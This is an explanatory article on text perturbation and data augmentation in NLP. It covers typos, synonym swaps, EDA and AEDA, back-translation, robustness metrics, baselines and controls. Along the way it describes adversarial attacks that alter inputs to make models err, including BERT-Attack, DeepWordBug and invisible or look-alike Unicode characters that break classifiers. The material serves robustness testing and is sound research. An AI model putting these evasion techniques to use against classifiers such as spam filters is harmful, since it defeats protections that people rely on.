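# Text perturbation and data augmentation for testing NLP robustness, and how to compare methods fairly

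## Perturbed text, its two uses and how robustness is measured

A text perturbation is a deliberate change to a text, made to see whether a model's output changes. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, use perturbations to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when the wording of its input varies. They also use the same kinds of edit for data augmentation, which adds altered or generated examples to a model's training data. The testing side grew out of image recognition. In 2013 researchers showed that changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the early literature by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), dates the move to text to 2017.

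### One sentence and four edits

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a line from a film review to illustrate the range of possible edits in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. A model that classifies reviews as positive or negative should label the line positive. The typo below comes from their paper, and the other three edits are constructed examples.

| Edit | Text | Correct answer |
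|---|---|---|
| None | I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy. | Positive |
| Typo | I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy. | Positive |
| Synonym swap | I watch a clever, sweet and playful romantic comedy. | Positive |
| Back-translation | I'm watching a romantic comedy that is clever, gentle and playful. | Positive |
| Sentiment reversal | I watch a dull, sour and joyless romantic comedy. | Negative |

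Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back, which usually produces a paraphrase (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*).

An example's label is its correct answer. Typos, synonym swaps and back-translation are meant to be label-preserving, which means the correct answer stays the same after the edit. The sentiment reversal is label-changing. Whether a model should keep its answer therefore depends on the kind of edit. A model that still answers "positive" after both edits is right about the misspelled review but wrong about the reversed one.

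Xie and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let *x* be an original text, *x̂* any text that the editing procedure can produce from it, and *f\** a perfect classifier. The procedure is valid only if *f\**(*x̂*) = *f\**(*x*) for every such *x̂*. Few automatic procedures meet that standard. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) points out that many preserve the label only with high probability, and that one randomly added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

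Chen and colleagues' own synonym example changes "playful" to "naughty", which leaves the review positive but describes a different film. They also show a worse example from BERT-Attack, a program that replaces words to fool a model. It changed "I love the way that it took chances" to "I hate the way that it took chances". The model correctly changed its answer from positive to negative, but the program counted this as a success.

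### Why text is harder to alter than images

Zhang and colleagues list three differences between images and text. First, text is discrete. A program can raise a pixel's value by a hundredth, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "sweet" to "sour". Second, people easily notice a changed character or word. Third, such a change can easily alter the meaning. Deleting a negation flips the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering single pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

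If nobody can see the difference between two images, the correct label cannot have changed. Text researchers lack this safeguard because, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) state in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, all changes to text are perceptible.

The one exception is an edit to how computers store the text, which, unlike an edit to the wording, can be invisible to readers. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, inserted invisible characters and swapped letters for look-alikes with different underlying codes. The text looked the same on screen, yet a single such insertion could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three could functionally break most of them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both kinds of edit survived transmission by SMS and its successor RCS, and looked identical on Android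 phones and iPhones.

Researchers have had to replace invisibility with other criteria. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the widely used TextAttack software library, divides attacks into those that require the altered text to look much like the original, with perhaps a few characters changed, and those that require it to mean the same. Neither criterion guarantees a text that a person would accept as normal. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, compare two altered versions of a review that opens "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One changes "graced" to "gaced", which a reader might take for a typing error. The other, made by replacing individual words with synonyms, begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike".

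Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that edits be imperceptible, arguing that real users make visible typos and a useful test should include them. For question answering, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats an edit as preserving meaning if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. This standard is practical, but someone still has to check that each edit meets it.

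### The models and the tasks

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a probability for each. A small edit can change those probabilities greatly. In an example that Bayer and colleagues reproduce, a classifier gave a news item about the South African township of Soweto a 57% probability of being "World" news. When one letter was changed, making "mood" into "mooP", the classifier chose "Sci/Tech" with a probability of 95%.

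Classifiers learn from labelled examples, which researchers divide into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train or how many augmented copies to add. They use the test set only for the final score, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without learning anything general.

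Many early classifiers learned their task largely from scratch. A pretrained model has already processed a large body of unlabelled text, for instance by predicting missing words, before it is fine-tuned on a smaller labelled set for one task. BERT and RoBERTa, which appear in many perturbation experiments, are pretrained models. A large language model (LLM) is a much bigger pretrained model that generates text and can take its task from written instructions, called the prompt, often without fine-tuning for that task. When researchers test an LLM, they perturb the prompt.

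Bayer and colleagues cite evidence that many augmentation methods don't improve large pretrained models, which are already insensitive to the variations these methods introduce. Yet Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone still lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial LLM from Anthropic, by roughly 2% on a standard exam-style test.

Four kinds of task recur in this literature:

- Sentiment analysis asks whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The IMDB dataset holds 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing; SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes consist of much shorter film-review texts, and Yelp and Amazon supply reviews of businesses and products.
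- Textual entailment gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The usual dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus.
- Question classification sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, so that "Who wrote Hamlet?" goes under persons. The standard dataset is TREC. Sorting news by topic, with the AG's News dataset, is a close relative.
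- Multiple-choice questions are now a common way to test LLMs. MMLU covers many school and professional subjects, ARC school science, GPQA graduate-level science and MedQA medical licensing exams.

In an entailment example from Alzantot and colleagues, replacing one word changed the model's answer. The premise described a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis was "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The model answered "entailment" with 86% confidence, but "contradiction" when "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis. The model was small and dates from 2018, so the example is weak evidence about present systems, but the same form of test is still used.

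### Altering the test and altering the training set

In a robustness test, the researcher alters the test inputs but not the model. The edits may be fixed in advance, such as one random typo per sentence, or they may come from an adversarial attack, a program that searches for an edit that causes the target model to make an error. In data augmentation, the researcher tries to get a better model by adding altered examples to the training data, then trains the model and scores it, normally on unaltered test data. Bayer and colleagues give several reasons for adding examples: expert labelling is expensive, some categories are rare, and artificial text can stand in for private data.

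The two uses share many methods. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a toolkit that runs 16 published attacks and reuses their components to augment training data. Adversarial training uses the attack texts themselves as training examples. Training on edits that expose a weakness may not fix it, so the effect needs its own test. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 successful attack texts to their sentiment model's training set and retrained the model from scratch. The new model classified those 1,000 texts almost perfectly but was no harder to attack on the test set.

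Faulty edits also affect training and testing differently. Training can tolerate some wrong labels, and techniques such as label smoothing treat every label as slightly uncertain. In a test, if an edit changes the correct answer and nobody notices, the score includes a mistake that the model did not make.

### Four numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right, for a clean accuracy of 90%. An attack then tries to alter each of those 90 inputs and makes the model wrong on 60 of them. It skips the ten inputs that the model already got wrong.

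The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a valid edit that makes the model wrong: 60 out of 90, or 67%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs still answered correctly afterwards: 30 out of 100, or 30%. With this way of counting, a simple relation connects them:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

TextAttack reports a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, against a sentiment model on 200 Rotten Tomatoes examples. The model classified 157 correctly before the attack, and the attack caused it to misclassify 128 of those. The attack's success rate was therefore 81.5% (128 of 157), and the model's accuracy under attack was 14.5% (29 of 200).

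The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. If a weaker model gets only 60 of the 100 inputs right and the attack breaks 36 of those, the attack success rate is 60%. This is lower than the 67% above, so the weaker model looks more robust. But its accuracy under attack is 24%, so it gives fewer correct answers than the stronger model. Readers need clean accuracy alongside either figure to interpret it.

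Papers also calculate these measures differently. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) computes the success rate only on correctly classified inputs, to keep clean accuracy from confounding the result. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the number of wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples, which could give 70% in the first example above if the ten original errors are also counted. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the attack success rate. If the success rate covers only the 90 attacked inputs, this gives 33%, compared with 30% under the definition used here. The same paper notes that the result depends on how often the attack may query the model, and that the field had no established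 protocol. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the particular attack as well as the model.

All these figures measure the worst case, in which a single harmful edit makes the input count as a failure. Chen and colleagues also compute an average, which is the share of an input's altered versions that the model still gets right. If a model gets 99 of 100 misspelled versions of a review right, it scores zero for that review on the worst-case measure and 99% on the average. The worst-case measure suits a spam filter facing a determined sender, while the average is closer to what ordinary users who type badly experience.

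Flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted answer changes after an edit. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If ten answers in 100 change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the flip rate is 20% but accuracy is unchanged. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, note that flip rate also misses any shift in probability that doesn't change the answer, such as a fall from 95% to 85% for "yes".

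### Baselines and controls

Any of these scores means little without a baseline, which is an existing or simpler method that a new method has to beat under the same conditions. Alzantot and colleagues built an attack that evolves a population of altered reviews over many rounds, and it succeeded on 97% of the film reviews it attacked. They also ran the word-replacement step greedily, without the evolution, and it succeeded on 52%, so the evolutionary search added 45 points.

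A control tests whether the supposed cause produced the effect by repeating the experiment with that cause removed or replaced by something neutral. For example, an augmentation method may beat ordinary training only because it doubles the size of the training set, and training on duplicated originals would reveal this. A new method needs a control as well as a baseline, because a baseline shows only whether the method improves on what was already available.

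Perturbation tests of LLMs need controls just as much. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and had one sentence of each case paraphrased, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

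## Typos, random edits and synonym replacement

Many perturbation programs don't use the target model. They choose where to edit the text at random or by a fixed rule, so researchers can prepare one altered test set and run any number of models on it.

### Character noise

The smallest edits damage the spelling of individual words. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, define four kinds and illustrate them with the word "noise":

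- A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters ("nosie").
- Middle scrambling reorders every letter except the first and last ("nisoe").
- Full scrambling reorders all the letters ("iones").
- A keyboard typo replaces one letter with a letter from an adjacent key ("noide").

Swaps and middle scrambling leave the first and last letters in place, so they apply only to words of at least four letters. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, restrict all their edits in this way and add two more, dropping a letter and inserting one. They also skip stop words (very common words such as "the"). They justify these restrictions with psychological research showing that people can read words whose inner letters are jumbled.

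Scanning software makes a different sort of error by confusing characters with similar shapes. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for robustness tests, imitates this by turning "like" into "l1ke" and "cat" into "ca+". A careful reader can see these substitutions, unlike the look-alike characters that Boucher and colleagues used.

Belinkov and Bisk measured the damage to translation systems using BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. One French-to-English system scored 42.5 on clean text, 10.5 on text with swaps, 8.3 with keyboard typos and 1.7 with full scrambling. These tests were extreme, since the program altered every eligible word. For a more realistic test, they collected real misspellings, which for French came from Wikipedia's edit history. These covered about 41% of the words in the French test set, and the system scored 17.4 when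 they were substituted in.

Training on noisy text helped, but mostly against the same kind of noise. After training on keyboard typos, the French system scored 38.9 on keyboard typos but only 10.6 on swaps and 16.9 on human errors. Training on a mixture of full scrambling, keyboard typos and human errors gave the best average over all test conditions, 35.7. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors by hand to see why artificial noise prepared the systems so badly for real mistakes. Roughly a third were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third were missing letters. None of their four noise generators imitates either kind directly.

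*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports a better result. Training on its mixture of artificial noise recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural misspellings. The choice of edits may explain part of the disagreement, because this mixture included inserted letters and Belinkov and Bisk's did not. The same training had no significant effect on another benchmark, MTNT.

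### What a typo does inside a model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Older word-level classifiers replace any unlisted word with a single "unknown" token, so they lose the word "playful" when it is misspelled. BERT and GPT models break an unfamiliar word into listed fragments. For example, a tokenizer that has "playful" as one token might split "plyaful" into "ply", "af" and "ul". That sequence is rare in the training data, and "ply" is also an unrelated word. The two extra tokens also shift every later token by two positions.

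Pruthi and colleagues found that splitting words into fragments makes a model less robust when an adversary chooses the typo, even though fragments preserve some of the word. A word-level model converts nearly all misspellings of a word to the same "unknown" token, so the adversary gains little by trying more of them. In a model that works on fragments or characters, each misspelling can produce a different input.

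Sensitivity is the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier from *n* misspelled versions of a sentence, divided by *n*. For a hundred misspellings, it ranges from 1/100 if they all become the same input to 1 if they all remain different. A single edit per review cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, but the program had tried every permitted edit until one changed the answer, so the drop shows the effect of search, not of random typos.

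Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied random edits inside the models themselves. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia articles and applied six kinds of edit at several rates. They then ran the passages through four sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. Their main measure of damage was the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. They also had the model continue the clean and altered passages and measured how far the two continuations differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on clean text, and these were its results on altered text:

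| Edit | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output change at 5% | Output change at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| WordNet synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

A loss of 3.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% per token. Keyboard typos at the 5% rate reduce this to about 0.3%, and synonyms reduce it to about 1.5%.

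However, the same rate affects different numbers of words. A 5% typo rate applies to characters and damages about 23% of five-letter words, while a 5% synonym rate changes at most 5% of words. Much of the gap between the rows may therefore come from the number of words affected. The ranking also depends on the measure, since at 30%, random tokens raise the loss more than typos do but change the output less.

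Chan and colleagues used a standard similarity index to compare GPT-2's activations on clean and altered text at each layer. Similarity was lowest for typos and random characters and comparatively high for shuffled text. But a typo that adds tokens also misaligns the two texts, so the index compares unrelated positions. The researchers warn that the low scores for typos reflect both this misalignment and real changes in the model's processing.

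Random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens constant, which allowed a more direct experiment. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran the model on damaged text, replaced the output of one head at a time with what that head had produced on clean text, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Recovery tended to be larger for heads that copy the tokens they attend to. After adjustment for the head's layer and the strength of its weights, the rank correlation between copying and recovery in the loss was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. These correlations do not establish that copying itself repairs the damage.

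At the 30% rate, the Qwen2.5 models' loss rose more than GPT-2's under typos and random tokens but less under shuffling. The two families divide text into tokens differently, so their losses are hard to compare. The larger Qwen2.5 model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so these results don't establish how today's much bigger models respond.

### Random edits: EDA and AEDA

Easy data augmentation, or EDA, uses random edits to make training examples. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, wanted a method that needs no trained model and only a dictionary of synonyms. It has two settings: *α*, the share of words to change, and *n_aug*, the number of new sentences to make from each original. For a sentence of *l* words, the procedure is:

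1. Set *n* = *αl*, so that longer sentences receive more edits.
2. Choose one of four operations at random:
   - Synonym replacement picks *n* words that are not stop words and replaces each with a random synonym.
   - Random insertion picks a random word that is not a stop word, finds a synonym for it and inserts the synonym at a random position. It does this *n* times.
   - Random swap exchanges two randomly chosen words, *n* times.
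   - Random deletion removes each word with probability *α*.
3. Give the new sentence the original's label and add it to the training set.
4. Repeat until the original has *n_aug* altered versions.

The film review from the previous section has nine words, so *α* = 0.1 gives about one edit. Random insertion could produce "I watch funniness a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy", and random swap "I romantic a smart, sweet and playful watch comedy". Both sentences are unnatural but still read as praise. Random deletion often leaves a short text unchanged, so some of the augmented examples are copies of the original. The chance that all nine words survive is 0.9⁹, or 39%, at *α* = 0.1, and 63% at *α* = 0.05, the setting that Wei and Zou recommend for small datasets.

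Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks: film reviews, customer reviews, subjective versus objective sentences, question types, and lists of pros and cons. They used a recurrent and a convolutional neural network, older designs that learned each task without large-scale pretraining. EDA raised the two models' average accuracy by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full datasets. With EDA and half the data, the models averaged 88.6%, slightly above their 88.3% without EDA on all the data.

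All four operations helped at low edit rates, and *α* = 0.1 worked well throughout. At higher rates, synonym replacement, swaps and especially deletion hurt performance. To check that the edits preserved labels, Wei and Zou ran original and altered sentences through a trained network and plotted its internal representations. The altered sentences lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence, since a network insensitive to a deleted "not" would also produce similar representations for the two sentences.

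Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) objected that EDA's deletions and substitutions can remove information a classifier needs. Their alternative, AEDA, inserts only punctuation, so it keeps every word in its original order. The program picks a random number between one and a third of the sentence's length, chooses that many positions, and puts a random mark from a set of six (. ; ? : ! ,) at each. The review might become "I watch ; a smart, sweet and ? playful romantic comedy".

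They reran EDA with the original code but had to split the data into training and test sets themselves. The table shows average percent accuracy over the five tasks and two networks, with Wei and Zou's results under 2019 and the rerun under 2021.

| Training examples | No augmentation, 2019 | EDA, 2019 | No augmentation, 2021 | EDA, 2021 | AEDA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
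| 2,000 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| 5,000 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| Full set | 87.8 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 88.4 |

In the rerun, EDA helped only with 500 examples and lowered accuracy on every larger set. Karimi and colleagues suspect that their results differ from the original ones because the data were divided differently. Another likely cause is that they made 16 altered versions of each sentence at every training-set size, whereas Wei and Zou recommend 16 for 500 examples but only four for 5,000 or more. Neither paper reports a copy baseline, which trains on duplicates of the original sentences.

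Wei and Zou expected EDA to bring negligible improvement for pretrained models such as BERT. Karimi and colleagues tested BERT with one altered version of each training sentence. AEDA raised its accuracy from 91.10% to 91.76% on SST-2 and from 97.0% to 97.2% on TREC, while EDA lowered both scores. The TREC test set has 500 questions, so AEDA's gain there is one more correct answer.

### Where substitute words come from

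EDA takes its synonyms from a dictionary, but programs can also find substitutes in other ways, each with its own typical failures. The table compares substitutes from the main sources for words in a constructed sentence, a favourable review of a dinner theatre: "The pie was expensive but the actors were fantastic." All the substitutes come from published papers, but the language models predicted theirs for a shorter review, "the actors are fantastic".

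| Source | Substitution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | actors → thespians | Same meaning, rarer word |
| WordNet, another sense | actors → workers | Wrong sense |
| HowNet | pie → popcorn | Different food, same sentiment |
| Ordinary word embeddings | expensive → inexpensive | Antonym |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | expensive → costly | Same meaning |
| Language model | fantastic → terrible | Changed label |
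| Language model given the label "positive" | fantastic → entertaining | Same label, different praise |

**WordNet** is a hand-built dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. It lists "actor" with "thespian" and the obscure "histrion" in one set, and with "doer" and "worker" in another. A program that ignores context can pick from the wrong set. In one of Wei and Zou's examples, synonym replacement turns "back roads" into "backward road". Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, regard this lack of context as the main weakness of synonym replacement. WordNet is also limited because it has few or no synonyms for many words.

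**HowNet** offers many more candidates than WordNet. It describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) lets one word replace another if the two share a part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. On film reviews from SST-2, this gave an average of 11 substitutes per word, compared with about three from WordNet. HowNet gave 63 substitutes for "pie", including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate", while WordNet gave none.

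These are foods but not synonyms of "pie". Words that share sememes often only belong to the same category. The swap rarely matters in sentiment analysis, where a review of expensive popcorn is as favourable as one of expensive pie. It would matter in textual entailment, because "She ate a pie" does not imply "She ate popcorn".

**Word embeddings** represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that appear around it in a large body of text. A program looks for substitutes among the words with the nearest vectors. But these can include opposites, which appear in much the same surroundings because they can describe the same things. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and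 the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

Their remedy, counter-fitting, moves the vectors after training. It uses 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing dictionaries. The distance *d* between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Counter-fitting adjusts all the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

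- Each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − *d*), which pushes the two words apart until they are at right angles.
- Each synonym pair adds *d*, which pulls the two words together.
- Each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start adds max(0, *d* − *d*₀), where *d*₀ is their original distance. This keeps the rest of the vocabulary in place.

For example, if "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.2, the pair adds an antonym penalty of 0.8. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, GloVe's rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

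Counter-fitting did not remove every error. The neighbours of "expensive" still included "afford", a verb that cannot replace it, and the neighbours of "British" still included "London" and "BBC". With another set of embeddings, "bride" and "groom" remained too close. A program that uses counter-fitted embeddings needs further checks, such as requiring a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word.

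**Language models** can choose substitutes that fit the context. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, removed a word from a sentence and had a model predict replacements from the words on both sides. For "actors" in "the actors are fantastic", suitable replacements include "characters", "movies" and "stories", which are not synonyms but keep the review natural and positive. A temperature setting, *τ*, controls the variety by raising each predicted probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling. When *τ* is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word, and when it is very high, all words in the vocabulary are almost equally likely.

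The method fails when the word being replaced determines the label. Both "fantastic" and "terrible" fit "The actors are ___", and the model has no information about which one the reviewer meant. Kobayashi therefore gave the model the sentence's label as an additional input and trained it further on the labelled data. Its most likely substitutes for "fantastic" then included "funny", "honest", "good" and "entertaining" when the label was "positive", and "tired", "forgettable", "bad" and "dull" when it was "negative".

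In *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to BERT, a masked language model, which is pretrained to predict hidden words. BERT adds a vector to each token to mark whether it belongs to the first or second of two input sentences. To make conditional BERT (CBERT), they replaced this marker with one for the label and fine-tuned the model to predict hidden words in labelled sentences. They then used it to replace one or two words at a time.

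Both papers measured the effect on a convolutional and a recurrent network over the same six classification tasks. Average accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Augmentation | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| WordNet synonyms | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| Language model | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Language model with label | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| CBERT | 79.6 | 79.4 |

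WordNet synonyms gave no benefit on average. Adding the label helped both kinds of language model by less than one point each. Wu and colleagues copied the first four rows from Kobayashi's paper rather than rerunning them, so small differences between the BERT rows and the others could reflect a different set-up.

The best CBERT-augmented network reached 82.1% on SST-2, while BERT used directly as a classifier scored 91.1% in Karimi and colleagues' tests. The data splits differ, but the gap is large. Someone who can run BERT to generate training examples for a small network would usually do better by fine-tuning BERT itself, unless the finished classifier has to be small or fast.

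*Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) points out that CBERT's label marker depends on a feature specific to BERT. Putting the label before the sentence worked about as well on three datasets and also suits other models. With ten labelled examples per class, Chen, Tam and colleagues measured 78.8% on AG's News without augmentation, 79.4% after synonym replacement and 76.8% after language-model replacement. The 95% confidence intervals extended at least five points either side of each figure, so these differences are too small to rank the three.

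### TextFlint as a catalogue of edits

Results on typos or synonyms are hard to reproduce if every team writes its own editing program. Gui and colleagues collected 20 general edits and 60 task-specific ones in the TextFlint toolkit. The general edits include keyboard typos, scanning errors, WordNet synonyms and words predicted by a masked language model. Users list the edits and their rates in a configuration file (for example, scanning errors at a rate of 0.3), which other researchers can reuse. The toolkit also includes 6,903 ready-made test sets produced from 24 existing datasets.

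TextFlint keeps these edits separate from its 16 adversarial attacks, which come from TextAttack and need the target model's predictions. It also records which tasks each edit suits. One edit changes "There is an apple on the desk" to "There is an imponderable on the desk". This is a fair test for a program that labels parts of speech, since "imponderable" is also a noun, but the change in meaning would make it useless for most other tasks.

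## Back-translation and paraphrasing

Back-translation and paraphrase models rewrite the whole sentence, whereas replacing single words leaves its order and grammar mostly unchanged. Rewriting the whole sentence gives more variety but makes it harder to see where the meaning may have changed.

### The round trip through another language

Back-translation began as a way to train translation systems. An English-to-German system learns from pairs of English and German sentences, which are scarce, while German text on its own is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used a German-to-English system to translate German sentences and added the resulting pairs to the training data. Only the English side of these pairs was artificial, so the system still learned to produce German that people had written.

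In a control experiment on Turkish-to-English translation, back-translating English sentences already in the training set raised BLEU by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.7 points for new English sentences. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on new text.

Training a translation system this way takes one translation per sentence. Paraphrasing takes two, out and back, and the result replaces text that a person wrote. Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018), in *QANet*, used the round trip to enlarge SQuAD, a question-answering dataset in which each answer is a phrase from a given paragraph. Their procedure was as follows:

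1. Split the paragraph into sentences. Leave the question alone, to avoid changing its meaning by accident.
2. Translate each sentence into French, the pivot language, and keep five translations.
3. Translate each of these back into English and again keep five, which gives 25 paraphrases per sentence.
4. Find the answer in each paraphrase of the sentence that contained it, by looking for words that share the most pairs of adjacent letters with the start and end of the old answer. Discard the paraphrase if no match reaches a minimum score.
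5. Build a new paragraph by picking one remaining paraphrase of each sentence at random.

The filter in step 4 removes paraphrases that have lost the answer, but it can accept a wrong answer. In Yu and colleagues' example, back-translation changed "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" to "Department of Preparatory Studies", and the program accepted this as the new answer. The resulting training example still teaches a model to find the right phrase, but the department's name in the paragraph is now wrong.

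Pluščec and Šnajder (2023) warn in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* that either translation can introduce errors, which is a particular problem for languages with poor translation systems.

### Beam search and sampling

At each step, a translation model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to build a sentence. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while beam search extends several of the most probable partial translations in parallel. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different sentences.

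Edunov, Ott and colleagues compared these methods in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). They measured how predictable the output was by its perplexity under a simple language model trained on human text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss described in the previous section. A perplexity of 75 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 75 equally likely words.

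| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 72 |
| Written by people | 75 |
| Sampling from the ten most probable tokens | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 500 |
| Beam search with words deleted, masked and shuffled | 2,824 |

Beam search produced text slightly more predictable than human writing. Unrestricted sampling produced much more varied text, and better training data for translation systems except when little translated text was available.

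Sampling also produced more errors. One German sentence in the paper means "These competing principles of fairness underlie not only the political debate." The sampled translation opened with "Mr President", which has no counterpart in the German. Beam search added nothing, but it reversed the relationship between the principles and the debate. Its translation was "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate", whereas in the German the debate is based on the principles. Beam search is safer than sampling, but the probable translations it finds can still be wrong.

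*Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example of unrestricted sampling adding an entire unrelated sentence. It attributes such errors partly to label smoothing, which trains the model to give every word in the vocabulary some probability. Sampling only from likely words, or training without label smoothing, kept the translation accurate and still gave some variety. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) tries another compromise, nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

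For classification data, Xie and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature, the same kind of setting that Kobayashi used for word replacement. At a temperature of 0, every run gave the same valid paraphrase, and at 1 the paraphrases were diverse but barely readable. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. *Text AutoAugment* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) followed this advice in a typical back-translation baseline, with German as the pivot and a temperature of 0.8.

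### How a round trip can reverse a review

A round trip can change the correct answer even when each translation is defensible on its own. Both examples below are constructed.

| Original | French | Returned text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an hour there is no more suspense. | Au bout d'une heure, y a plus de suspense. | After an hour there is more suspense. | Negative becomes positive |
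| The acting isn't great. | Le jeu des acteurs n'est pas terrible. | The acting isn't terrible. | Negative becomes mildly positive |

In casual French, people often drop "ne", the first half of a negative. Without it, "plus de suspense" can mean either "no more suspense" or "more suspense". The return model has only the French sentence as input, so it may choose the wrong meaning. In the other example, "pas terrible" is an idiom for "not great". A word-for-word translation gives "not terrible", which turns a complaint into faint praise.

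Simple filters would miss the lost negation. The returned sentence is fluent, and every word in it also appears in the original.

### Consistency training

Xie and colleagues used back-translation on texts that have no labels. Their method, unsupervised data augmentation (UDA), trains a classifier to give an unlabelled text and its paraphrase the same answer. The loss has two parts:

loss = −log *p*(*y*\* | *x*₁) + *λ* · CE(*p̃*(*y* | *x*₂), *p*(*y* | *x̂*₂))

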